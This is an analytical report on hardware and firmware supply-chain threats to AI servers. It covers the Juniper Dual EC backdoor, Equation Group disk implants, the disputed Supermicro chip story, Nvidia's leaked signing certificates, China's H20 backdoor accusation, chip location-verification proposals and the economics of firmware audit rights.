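In December 2015 Juniper Networks, another American maker of network equipment, announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Someone had changed Juniper's source code, and Juniper had distributed the changes in its official releases for more than three years. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) explains what the changes did, based on reverse-engineering dozens of versions of the firmware.

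One change, made in 2012, replaced little more than a constant in the random-number generator, but it could let the intruder read traffic on virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections companies use to link their offices. Another, made by April 2013, added a fixed password that gave administrator access to anyone who knew it.

ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC, which has a secret internal number, s, and two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the resulting point's x-coordinate. It also multiplies P by s, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the next secret number. This is safe as long as nobody knows a number d for which P = dQ. Anyone who does can turn the output into the next secret, because

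d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP.

The output leaves out two of the coordinate's 32 bytes, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Finding d from P and Q is believed to be infeasible, but someone who chooses Q can pick d first and calculate Q from it. The 2012 change replaced Juniper's Q, presumably so that the intruder would know d.

Juniper had made the attack possible in 2008, when it added Dual EC. Its programmers meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden it. But two functions shared a loop counter, so the second generator never ran. The firewall also sends a random number unencrypted at the start of each VPN connection, and Juniper lengthened that number from 20 bytes to 32. The attack requires about 26 bytes. An accredited laboratory certified ScreenOS without noticing that the second generator was idle, and several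 experienced researchers who suspected a mistake still missed it.

Checkoway and colleagues tested the attack on a firewall they had bought. They put their own Q into the firmware, recorded VPN connections and decrypted each one using only that connection's traffic. Their device had no certificate for checking firmware signatures, so it accepted the modified firmware unsigned. The original intruder did not need this gap, because Juniper itself released the altered code. For the same reason, attestation would not have caught the change. Testing the generator would not have helped either, because its output looked just as random as before.

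The evidence for what changed and roughly when is very strong, because anyone with the old firmware can check it. Nobody has publicly established who made the changes or how they got in, and Juniper has declined to give details. Juniper's first fix restored its original Q. The company has never explained how it generated that number, so outsiders can't rule out that someone knows the matching d. Juniper agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the research.

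### The Equation Group's disk firmware

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, named a team of hackers that had been active since at least 2001 the Equation Group. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes two modules that rewrite hard drive firmware. The later module could rewrite the firmware of 12 categories of drive, from makers including Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and Toshiba. The altered firmware remained after the disk was reformatted and the operating system reinstalled, and it gave the group a hidden place to store data.

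The group did this after delivery. It first infected a computer by other means, then sent new firmware to the drive using the drive's own commands, many of them undocumented. The drives presumably lacked an effective signature check, which would have rejected the new firmware.

Kaspersky did find signs of interception elsewhere in the group's work. After a scientific conference in Houston, some participants received by post a CD of the proceedings that tried to install the group's malware. Kaspersky did not believe the organisers had done this on purpose, but could not establish how the discs had been altered. It also found an infected installation disc for Oracle software.

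Kaspersky's researchers made the discovery partly by luck, when they were studying a different piece of malware on a heavily infected computer in the Middle East and noticed a module that didn't belong to it. Their technical evidence is good because they recovered the modules, but the evidence about who wrote them is less direct. Kaspersky did not name the NSA, but according to The Next Web, a former NSA employee told Reuters that the agency had developed the technique.

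### The disputed Supermicro reports

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on motherboards from the American server maker Supermicro during manufacture. The boards had gone to almost 30 companies, according to a summary by the security journalist Krebs (2018). Bloomberg said Amazon had found such chips while considering whether to buy the company Elemental, and that Apple had found one too.

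Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story. Apple wrote to Congress, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, called the story "100 percent a lie". Supermicro hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co, which found nothing to support the claims. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements. The agencies were expressing confidence in the companies, not reporting the results of a separate investigation. Supermicro (2021) quotes Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, as saying he had seen no evidence of manipulation, and the NSA as saying it was "befuddled" by the report.

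Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021. According to DCD, a data-centre trade publication, the new report alleged that in 2010 the US Department of Defense found thousands of its servers sending network data to China because of hidden chips. It also described an incident at Intel in 2014 and an FBI investigation that began in 2012. Several of its named sources said the FBI had briefed them. The NSA replied that it could not confirm the alleged incident had happened.

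The story's weakest point is the lack of physical evidence. Supermicro's chief executive said in 2018 that Bloomberg had never produced an affected motherboard (MacRumors, *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain*, 2018). Schneier (2018) argued in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* that if anyone had planted such chips in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared. None seems to have appeared since. Governments can keep evidence secret, but the claim was about thousands of boards, many of them in private companies. According to SecurityWeek, many experts agree that such a chip could be built, so the story is possible, but a buyer should not count it as a known attack.

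The reports still caused Supermicro's share price to collapse, and the company moved manufacturing out of China because customers were worried. Those customers had leverage even without proof because they could buy servers elsewhere.

### AI servers in transit

AI servers have also had devices hidden in them on the way to customers, apparently for law enforcement. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had put location trackers in some shipments they suspected would end up in China illegally. A 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones in the packaging, and others inside the servers, according to the Reuters text in Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Another source had seen images of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers.

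Reuters's unnamed sources did not know who had installed the trackers or where. Dell said it was not aware of any such government programme, and Nvidia said it does not put secret trackers in its products. Reuters did not suggest that the trackers could read the servers' data. The trackers are also separate from proposals for chips that report their own location. But anyone who can open a server to hide a tracker could also add or replace a part.

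In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and a logistics firm repackaged them in unmarked boxes. To deceive auditors, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to loosen and move serial-number stickers. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that one of the three, Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, a serial number on a sticker is weak evidence that a server is genuine. A dummy could not have produced an attestation report, because it had no working GPU to sign one.

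Thieves have also stolen more than $100 million worth of computing and related equipment in transit since June 2026, according to an NBC report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. Their methods include hacking accounts and faking GPS signals. These thefts show that criminals, as well as intelligence agencies, can get hold of this equipment before it arrives. None of them involves spying on the buyer, and there appears to be no public case of anyone altering an AI server to spy on its buyer.

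### Nvidia's stolen signing certificates

An attacker who can sign code as the vendor can pass off malicious code as genuine without touching the shipment. In early 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and published about 20 gigabytes of stolen files. The files included two code-signing certificates, which Nvidia had used to show that its Windows drivers and programs were genuine. Within days, at least two malicious or unknown files with Nvidia's signature appeared on VirusTotal, a database of suspected malware.

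Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. But Windows still accepted some old signatures so that old hardware would keep working. Microsoft's policy allowed drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015, according to Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022). The certificate that expired in 2014 clearly qualified, so an attacker who already had administrator rights on a Windows computer could use it to load a malicious driver into the kernel.

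Neither of Nvidia's certificates worked for drivers on computers running Windows 10 build 1607 or later with secure boot on, which required a stricter type of certificate, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*. The certificates also gave no control over the GPU's firmware, which the chip checks with a different key. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained a firmware-signing key.

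A firmware signing key would be far more valuable to an intruder than a driver certificate. Microsoft can change which driver certificates Windows accepts through an update, although not every part of Windows checks whether a certificate has been withdrawn. Nvidia might not be able to withdraw a firmware key from GPUs it had already sold, because the fingerprint they check it against is probably fixed in the silicon. An intruder with the key and administrator rights on an H100 server could presumably replace the firmware that the driver supplies, and the GPU would run the malicious version with access to the model weights.

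Attestation should still reveal that firmware to owners who check the reports, unless the thief could also sign false reference values.

### What each method costs an attacker

There are no reliable public prices for these attacks, but what each one requires gives a rough idea of the cost.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a shipment | Delivery details, access to the goods, a workshop and skilled staff | One shipment's buyer |
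| Adding a chip in the factory | A custom chip and help from someone in design or production | Buyers of the altered boards |
| Changing the vendor's source code | Access to the code, and a change that reviewers will miss | Every customer who installs the release |
| Stealing a firmware-signing key | A break-in at the vendor, then a way to load firmware on each target | Any device that accepts the key |
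| Using an existing flaw | Knowledge of the flaw and a way to reach the device | Any device without the fix |

Using an existing flaw usually takes the least effort because the vendor has already delivered the faulty code to every customer. The attacker needs no one in a warehouse or factory and can choose targets later. The MegaRAC flaw let an attacker create an administrator account with a forged web request. AI has also made such flaws easier to find, as the discoveries in EDK II showed. An existing flaw is less risky for the attacker too, since it looks like an accident if found, while an extra chip is physical proof of tampering. Schneier similarly wrote of the Supermicro story that there are easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor.

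Rewriting disk firmware is difficult even for an attacker who doesn't need to intercept the equipment. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?*, Kaspersky researcher Costin Raiu said it required the disk makers' private source code. Kaspersky counted more than 500 Equation Group victims but found only a few targeted with the group's module for rewriting disk firmware. It concluded that the group probably saved the module for its most valuable targets or for unusual circumstances.

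The Juniper intruder only had to replace one constant to make VPN traffic decryptable, because a weakness in Juniper's own code already exposed the generator's output. Adding a way to decrypt the traffic from scratch would have required extensive changes, which a reviewer might have noticed.

An implant is worth the effort when the target is hard to reach in other ways. It can work on a network with no known flaws, and a patch may not remove it. The NSA manager wrote that interception put access points into "hard target networks around the world". If an AI company patches quickly and keeps its BMCs on an isolated network, a government that wants the company's model weights therefore has more reason to consider intercepting the next equipment delivery.

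## China's accusation that Nvidia's H20 has a backdoor

Nvidia can change how its GPUs behave without intercepting a shipment, because it signs their firmware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator accused the company of building a backdoor, a hidden means of access or control, into the H20, a less powerful Hopper GPU that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. Nvidia denied the accusation, and the regulator published no technical evidence.

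### The bills and the summons

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Senator Tom Cotton's version would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export, such as regular location checks with a server, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a news report that the bill also left room for remote kill switches later. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, from July 2025, gave exporters a choice of methods, such as having a US company certify that it still controlled the chips or having the chips exchange messages with a trusted server.

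That month the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and provide supporting documents. According to TRT World, the regulator cited the American lawmakers' demands and said that US experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Caixin reports a stronger claim, that both technologies were built into the H20. The lawmakers had said only that the technology for location checks existed, not that Nvidia had installed it.

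Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argued that governments should not require such functions.

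Bloomberg reported in August that the Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* attributes the government's attitude to concern about US control over China's supply of high-end GPUs.

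### Later sales and Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 the US approved sales to China of the H200, a much faster Nvidia GPU from the same Hopper generation as the H20. The next month China let three of its largest technology companies buy it, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. If the Chinese regulator had found a backdoor in the H20, it would have had good reason to suspect such a closely related chip too. China's approval therefore suggests that the accusation was at least partly a bargaining move or a way to help Chinese chipmakers, although the government may have accepted the risk for commercial work.

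Nvidia announced its own monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, days after the US approved the H200 sales. A program that the customer installs on the server sends GPU measurements to Nvidia's cloud. The service was optional, and Nvidia said the program would be open source and that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to operators that refused. Some buyers learned within a year that an optional function would become a condition of purchase.

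The Chip Security Act also advanced when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

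By 9 December 2026 the House had included the bill in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The Commerce Department would then have 180 days to introduce the main requirements. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The US still allows H200 sales case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

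### What each function would need

The regulator's accusation combined tracking with remote shutdown, but they are different functions. Tracking can work without any ability to stop the chip.

In the most widely discussed kind of location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

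distance in kilometres ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can add delay, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal faster. To fake a location, the smuggler would probably have to extract the chip's key and use it to sign responses from a computer near the server. TEE.fail showed that attestation keys can be extracted from CPUs, so extracting the chip's key may be possible too.

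The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. Either is usually enough to identify the country the chip is in, but not who is using it over the internet.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would need only a firmware update to make its chips verify their location, and cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could do this with good accuracy worldwide. Nvidia can therefore truthfully deny that its chips have dedicated tracking hardware and still be able to add a location check.

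A licence check would stop the chip from working, or slow it down, unless it had a valid permit signed by the vendor. The owner could load the permit from a file, so the chip would not need an internet connection. If permits expired, the chip would need a clock or counter that the owner could not reset. The chip would also have to reject older firmware that lacked the check.

A chip can be shut down remotely only if a command can reach it and its firmware carries out that command. A GPU has no internet connection of its own, so the command would have to come through the server, a network card or a management controller. A temporary shutdown could end at the next restart, but a permanent one would need fuses or storage that the firmware can change after sale.

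| Function | Hardware it needs | Could Nvidia add it through a signed update? | Would it work on an isolated server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A private key unique to the chip and a network path through the server | Yes | No |
| Licence check | For expiring permits, a clock or counter the owner cannot reset | Probably, though an owner might bypass it if the hardware lacks a secure clock | Yes |
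| Remote shutdown | A path for the command; for permanent shutdown, fuses or storage the firmware can change | Yes for a temporary shutdown; unclear for a permanent one | No, unless someone delivers the command by hand |

The owner would still have to install the update, which on the H100 would probably come with the driver. An owner who kept the old driver would miss security fixes and eventually be unable to run new software.

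### Whether a switch would endanger everyone

Briefly's *Nvidia Says AI Chips Don't Have Kill Switch* quotes Reber calling built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Hospitals and air-traffic systems use Nvidia GPUs, and anyone who obtained the key to such a switch could try to turn them all off. Nvidia's own record supports this concern. Lapsus$ stole two of its code-signing certificates in 2022, and in 2026 the company had to fix products that contained hard-coded keys and credentials.

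A thief with Nvidia's firmware-signing key could already do similar damage, but would first have to get malicious firmware onto each machine. A remote switch would add to the danger because it would already be on every machine, ready to be triggered, even though customers already depend on Nvidia to protect one such key.

Reber also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip the US government promoted in the 1990s that would have let officials decrypt calls with keys held by government agencies. This example is less convincing because the best-known flaw in Clipper, which Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users avoid government access but did not let strangers listen in.

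Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a location check doesn't need a kill switch. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published by Transformer, makes the same point about checks based on signal delay. This is technically correct, because signing a random number doesn't stop a chip from working. But a location check can still create a security risk. The 2010 attack on a Broadcom network card began with firmware that mishandled a message from the network, and a GPU that answered location requests could have a similar flaw. Nvidia can reduce this risk by handling most of the communication in a program on the server, as Fleet Intelligence does.

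The legal assurance against kill switches is weaker than some supporters suggest. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing limits what a chip does outside a permitted area.) Under that wording, a company could still add a switch voluntarily, and Congress could require one later. Foster already plans a bill that would require operators to hold a licence for advanced GPUs, which would be verified before a chip could connect. If the US refused or withdrew an owner's licence, the effect could be much the same as a shutdown.

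A foreign buyer can therefore accept that today's location check is harmless and still worry about what a later update will add. Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that letting the US track and disable chips abroad would be an "enormous transfer of power".

### What evidence would help a buyer

Nvidia's denial is some evidence that the H20 has no backdoor, because the company would lose customers if anyone proved the denial false. But it would probably issue the same denial if it were hiding a backdoor under a secret government order. A buyer who can't read the firmware can't tell whether the denial is true, and the denial doesn't commit Nvidia to keeping backdoors out of the next update.

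Testing cannot settle the question either, because a hidden function could be triggered only by a secret 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so a tester trying a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Even if Nvidia is telling the truth, it cannot prove it by letting customers test the chip.

A review of the source code by independent experts would be much better evidence. They could look for code that checks permits or accepts commands to stop. They might still miss something subtle, as the laboratory that certified Juniper's firewalls did, and they would need to confirm that the code matched the firmware on the chips. They could do this by combining attestation with a reproducible build, which lets reviewers recreate Nvidia's release from the source. The buyer would still have to trust the silicon and have each update reviewed.

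Monitoring outgoing traffic is easier, since it needs no help from Nvidia. A buyer can put another company's firewall around its servers and investigate any unexpected connection. This could reveal a chip that regularly reports its location, but not a shutdown function that sends nothing until someone uses it. Encrypted messages are also hard to inspect at the firewall, so the buyer would do better to block everything except a short list of approved destinations.

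Isolating a server from all networks offers more protection, because no outside command can reach it. This suits a government laboratory better than a company that serves customers online. Isolation doesn't stop firmware from expiring on a preset date, and operators still have to bring in updates. An isolated server also can't answer location requests, so the bill's supporters suggest on-site inspections for such data centres.

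### The state's leverage and what it cost

China's regulator could demand an explanation from Nvidia because it could affect sales to the whole country. If one company refused Nvidia's terms, Nvidia could sell to another Chinese customer instead, but it could not replace the whole country's sales that way. The regulator could also require documents by law, and the government already wanted Chinese companies to buy more from domestic chipmakers. A single company that asked for source code would have none of these advantages in a market that Nvidia dominates.

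Even so, there is no public sign that Nvidia gave the regulator its firmware source code or a way to verify it, though the company did publicly deny the accusation.

Because of this pressure, Chinese companies lost access to chips that US law allowed them to buy. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total cost, but DeepSeek's experience shows how hard switching to Chinese chips could be. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese AI company had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, which the authorities had encouraged it to use. It went back to Nvidia chips for training. Huawei's own supply was also partly foreign. According to CSIS, it allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies.

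### The US restrictions on Huawei

The US had already made a similar decision in 2018, when Congress barred federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. American officials have said that Huawei can secretly get into mobile networks, but they have not published proof. They also argue more broadly that Chinese law can require a company to help the intelligence services. A Chinese official could make much the same argument about Nvidia and the US government, and neither argument depends on finding a backdoor in the current firmware.

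Britain began inspecting Huawei's source code in 2010, through a centre that Huawei funded and the British government supervised. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that the centre still could not be confident that the code it had studied was the code running in British networks. The centre had also found serious flaws, but Britain's cybersecurity agency did not attribute them to Chinese state interference. In 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after new US sanctions cast doubt on the company's chip supply.

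Replacing equipment was expensive for American buyers too. The US telecoms regulator estimated that removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from mostly small and rural networks would cost about $5 billion, and Congress eventually agreed to fund it. Those operators could at least buy established alternatives from Ericsson and Nokia.

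## Nvidia's market position and the security terms a buyer can obtain

A company that distrusts Nvidia's firmware has fewer alternatives than the carriers that replaced Huawei's equipment, and switching usually means changing its software too. Nvidia's dominance helps explain its high prices, but dominance alone does not explain the apparent lack of deals that give buyers stronger security terms, such as audit rights. Even a dominant vendor can profit by selling an audit right to a customer who values it at more than it costs to provide.

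### Nvidia's share of accelerators

Estimates of Nvidia's worldwide share run from about 65% to 98%, mostly because they count different things. Voronoi's *Ranked* compares computing power by converting five chip designers' shipments in the last quarter of 2025 into H100 equivalents, based on each chip's theoretical 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the same measure, and the upper end of most of its ranges is about twice the lower end because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales.

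Other estimates appear in SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*, The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* and an article from TheCCPress. Some originally came from the market research firms IDC and TechInsights.

| Market | Nvidia's share | What the estimate counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators from five designers, late 2025 | 65.5% | Computing power | Voronoi |
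| AI data-centre chips, 2026 | About 81% | Probably revenue | IDC, via SentiSense |
| AI data-centre chips, 2025 | About 92% | Unclear | TheCCPress |
| Data-centre GPUs only, 2023 | 98% | Units | TechInsights, via TheCCPress |
| Accelerator cards in China, 2025 | 55% | Units | IDC, via The Decoder |

The 98% excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips because they are not GPUs. Google and Amazon have mostly kept those chips for their own data centres, so an ordinary buyer could not have bought them. Without them, Nvidia has 89% of computing power by Voronoi's numbers, which may be how some press reports in 2026 arrived at about 90%. Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, so for a buyer large enough to get them, Nvidia's share of the available supply is between 65% and 89%.

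### Networking and the Mellanox purchase

Nvidia became a major maker of network cards in 2020, when it completed its $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox. Its ConnectX cards, BlueField DPUs and InfiniBand switches come from Mellanox's product lines. Before the purchase, buyers negotiated with separate vendors over GPUs and network cards, whereas in a DGX B300, Nvidia signs the firmware for both.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue excluding computing, which is roughly its networking revenue, rose from $3.7 billion in fiscal 2023 to $20.4 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, based on Epoch AI's figures. Its market share depends on the type of network. Nvidia is almost the only supplier of InfiniBand, and NVLink is its own technology. Ethernet is much more competitive. IDC put Nvidia at about a quarter of data-centre Ethernet switch revenue in the second quarter of 2025. A buyer who chooses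 Ethernet can therefore avoid Nvidia's switches, but not the NVLink chips that connect Nvidia's GPUs.

China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox on conditions. These included a ban on bundling (making customers buy one product to get another), according to Digital Watch's *China's market watchdog finds Nvidia violated antitrust law*. China's market regulator began investigating Nvidia's compliance in December 2024. In September 2025 it issued a one-sentence statement of its preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions, according to PBS's *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*.

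The finding may have little to do with bundling. Nvidia (2026) says in its August quarterly report that the regulator objected to the weaker chips that US export controls required the company to offer Chinese customers. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts saw the announcement as a way to gain leverage in that week's trade talks with the US. Fortune puts the possible fine at 1% to 5% of the previous year's sales in China, while Caixin Global's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025) gives a maximum of 10% of the previous year's revenue. Nvidia also lists restrictions on its networking business among the possible outcomes. Almost a year after the announcement, it still described the finding as preliminary.

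### Margins, shortages and switching costs

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, and the company expects it to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The fall seems to come from higher costs rather than competition. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, links rising costs to a change in Nvidia's pricing for the following fiscal year.

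Nvidia also can't make enough chips. Its August report mentions "certain supply constraints", and its commitments to buy components and factory capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. If a customer walks away over an audit clause during a shortage, Nvidia can sell those chips to another customer who is waiting for them.

The customer would also have to leave CUDA, the software layer that Nvidia released in 2007 and that researchers and companies have written code for ever since. To run that code on another maker's chips, the customer would have to translate it, and might then have to tune it to stop it running slowly. This could take months for a company that has written its own low-level GPU code, though a company that works only in PyTorch, a popular framework that supports several makers' chips, may have little to change. Since at least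 2024, Nvidia's licence has also forbidden reverse engineering the output of CUDA tools to make it run on other chips.

Most of this cost is the same however many chips a company buys. If moving to AMD took $50 million of engineering, a company buying 100,000 chips would spend $500 per chip on the move. A company buying 1,000 would spend $50,000 per chip, which is probably more than the chip itself costs. AI coding tools may be making such moves cheaper, but DeepSeek still went back to Nvidia after trying Huawei's chips.

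### A bargaining example

An invented example shows how each side's alternatives affect a negotiation. An Nvidia chip is worth $50,000 to a buyer. The buyer's best alternative is a different chip that would leave it with a gain of $5,000 after the price and the cost of changing its software, so it will pay at most $45,000 for Nvidia's chip. Nvidia could sell the same chip to another customer for $40,000, so it will not accept less. If the two split the difference, the price is $42,500.

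Now the buyer asks for the right to audit the firmware. The right is worth 4 to the buyer and costs Nvidia 3 to provide.

| | Without the audit right | With the audit right |
|---|---|---|
| Most the buyer will pay | 50 − 5 = 45 | 54 − 5 = 49 |
| Least Nvidia will accept | 40 | 40 + 3 = 43 |
| Price halfway between | 42.5 | 46 |
| Buyer's gain | 50 − 42.5 = 7.5 | 54 − 46 = 8 |
| Nvidia's income after the cost of the audit | 42.5 | 46 − 3 = 43 |

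Each side gains 0.5, so they agree on the audit. They would still agree if Nvidia had more power. If it could always charge the most the buyer would pay, the audit would raise the price from 45 to 49, and Nvidia would keep 46 after the cost of the audit instead of 45. They would also agree in a worse shortage. If the other customer would pay 44, the audit would raise the price from 44.5 to 48, and both sides would still gain.

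Market power and switching costs thus determine what the buyer pays for the audit right, but the buyer gets the right only if its value to the buyer (4) exceeds the vendor's cost of granting it (3). If Nvidia feared that its source code would leak to competitors and put that cost at 6, there would be no deal, but a small vendor with the same fear would refuse too.

The example assumes that the buyer knows what the audit is worth, receives all the benefit and risks nothing by asking for it. In practice, any of these assumptions may be false.

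### Quality that buyers cannot check

The first difficulty is that customers who can't tell a secure product from an insecure one will not pay extra for security, so vendors have little reason to spend money on it. Ross Anderson made this argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), applying an idea from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Akerlof's example was used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which further lowers the average quality of the cars for sale.

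In the example, suppose careful firmware development would be worth 4 per chip to the buyer and would cost Nvidia 3. A buyer who thinks there is a 50% chance that Nvidia will do the work will pay at most 2 extra. Nvidia would lose money by doing the work unless buyers were at least 75% confident that it would.

Buyers also can't easily judge the audit that is supposed to solve this, as Juniper's certified firewalls showed. If the buyer expects an audit to catch only half of what matters, the right may be worth 2 instead of 4, and the deal falls through. Anderson also pointed out that a vendor that pays for a certificate can choose the laboratory, so it has a reason to look for a lenient one.

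### One buyer's audit benefits the others

Nvidia's customers mostly run the same firmware. If one customer pays for an audit and Nvidia fixes the flaws the auditors find, the others, including that customer's competitors, benefit without paying.

Suppose a thorough review costs $3 million and is worth $400,000 to each of 20 customers. It is worth $8 million to them together, but none of them would pay for it alone. Joint audits are one way to share the cost. A large cloud company that valued the review at $10 million, however, would pay for it even if no one else contributed. Small buyers may therefore already benefit from reviews that larger ones have paid for, though they can't check this or choose what the reviewers examine.

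### Spence's marginal customer

A monopolist may also choose the wrong level of security for its customers as a whole. Michael Spence showed why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A company that charges everyone the same price can raise it only as far as its least committed customer will accept. So when it considers an improvement, it looks at what that marginal customer would pay for it:

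vendor's gain per chip = extra amount the marginal customer would pay − extra cost

benefit to everyone per chip = extra amount the average customer would pay − extra cost.

Suppose half of Nvidia's customers would pay $8 more per chip for better-protected firmware, while the other half would pay only $1 more and are close to buying elsewhere. The improvement costs $3 per chip and the average customer values it at $4.50, so it is worth making. But Nvidia could raise its price by only $1 without losing half its customers, so it leaves the firmware as it is.

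Nvidia would instead provide more security than the average customer wanted if the marginal customers were the ones most worried about it. That seems unlikely during a shortage, when the next customer in the queue probably cares most about getting chips soon.

Spence's argument applies better to firmware than to contract terms. Writing and maintaining different firmware for each customer would be expensive. But Nvidia already negotiates with its largest customers individually, and it could sell an audit right to those who want it without raising anyone else's price.

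### What Nvidia's contracts offer

Large customers' contracts are confidential, so most public evidence concerns the standard terms. The CUDA toolkit's licence, as Nvidia published it up to 2025, provides the software "as is" and limits Nvidia's total liability to $10. It also forbids reverse engineering, the main way outsiders have studied Nvidia's closed code. Such terms are common in software licences, and some countries' laws may limit their effect. But a customer who lost a model's weights through a flaw in CUDA could expect almost no compensation under this licence.

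Nvidia accepts larger obligations for other risks. In its August report, it disclosed that it has agreed to cover partners' losses over intellectual property. Many of these agreements have no stated maximum, so Nvidia may have to pay the full cost if someone sues a partner for infringing a patent by using Nvidia's technology. Nvidia also lists tax, product and employee liabilities as examples of what it has agreed to cover. The list does not include security breaches, but it is not complete.

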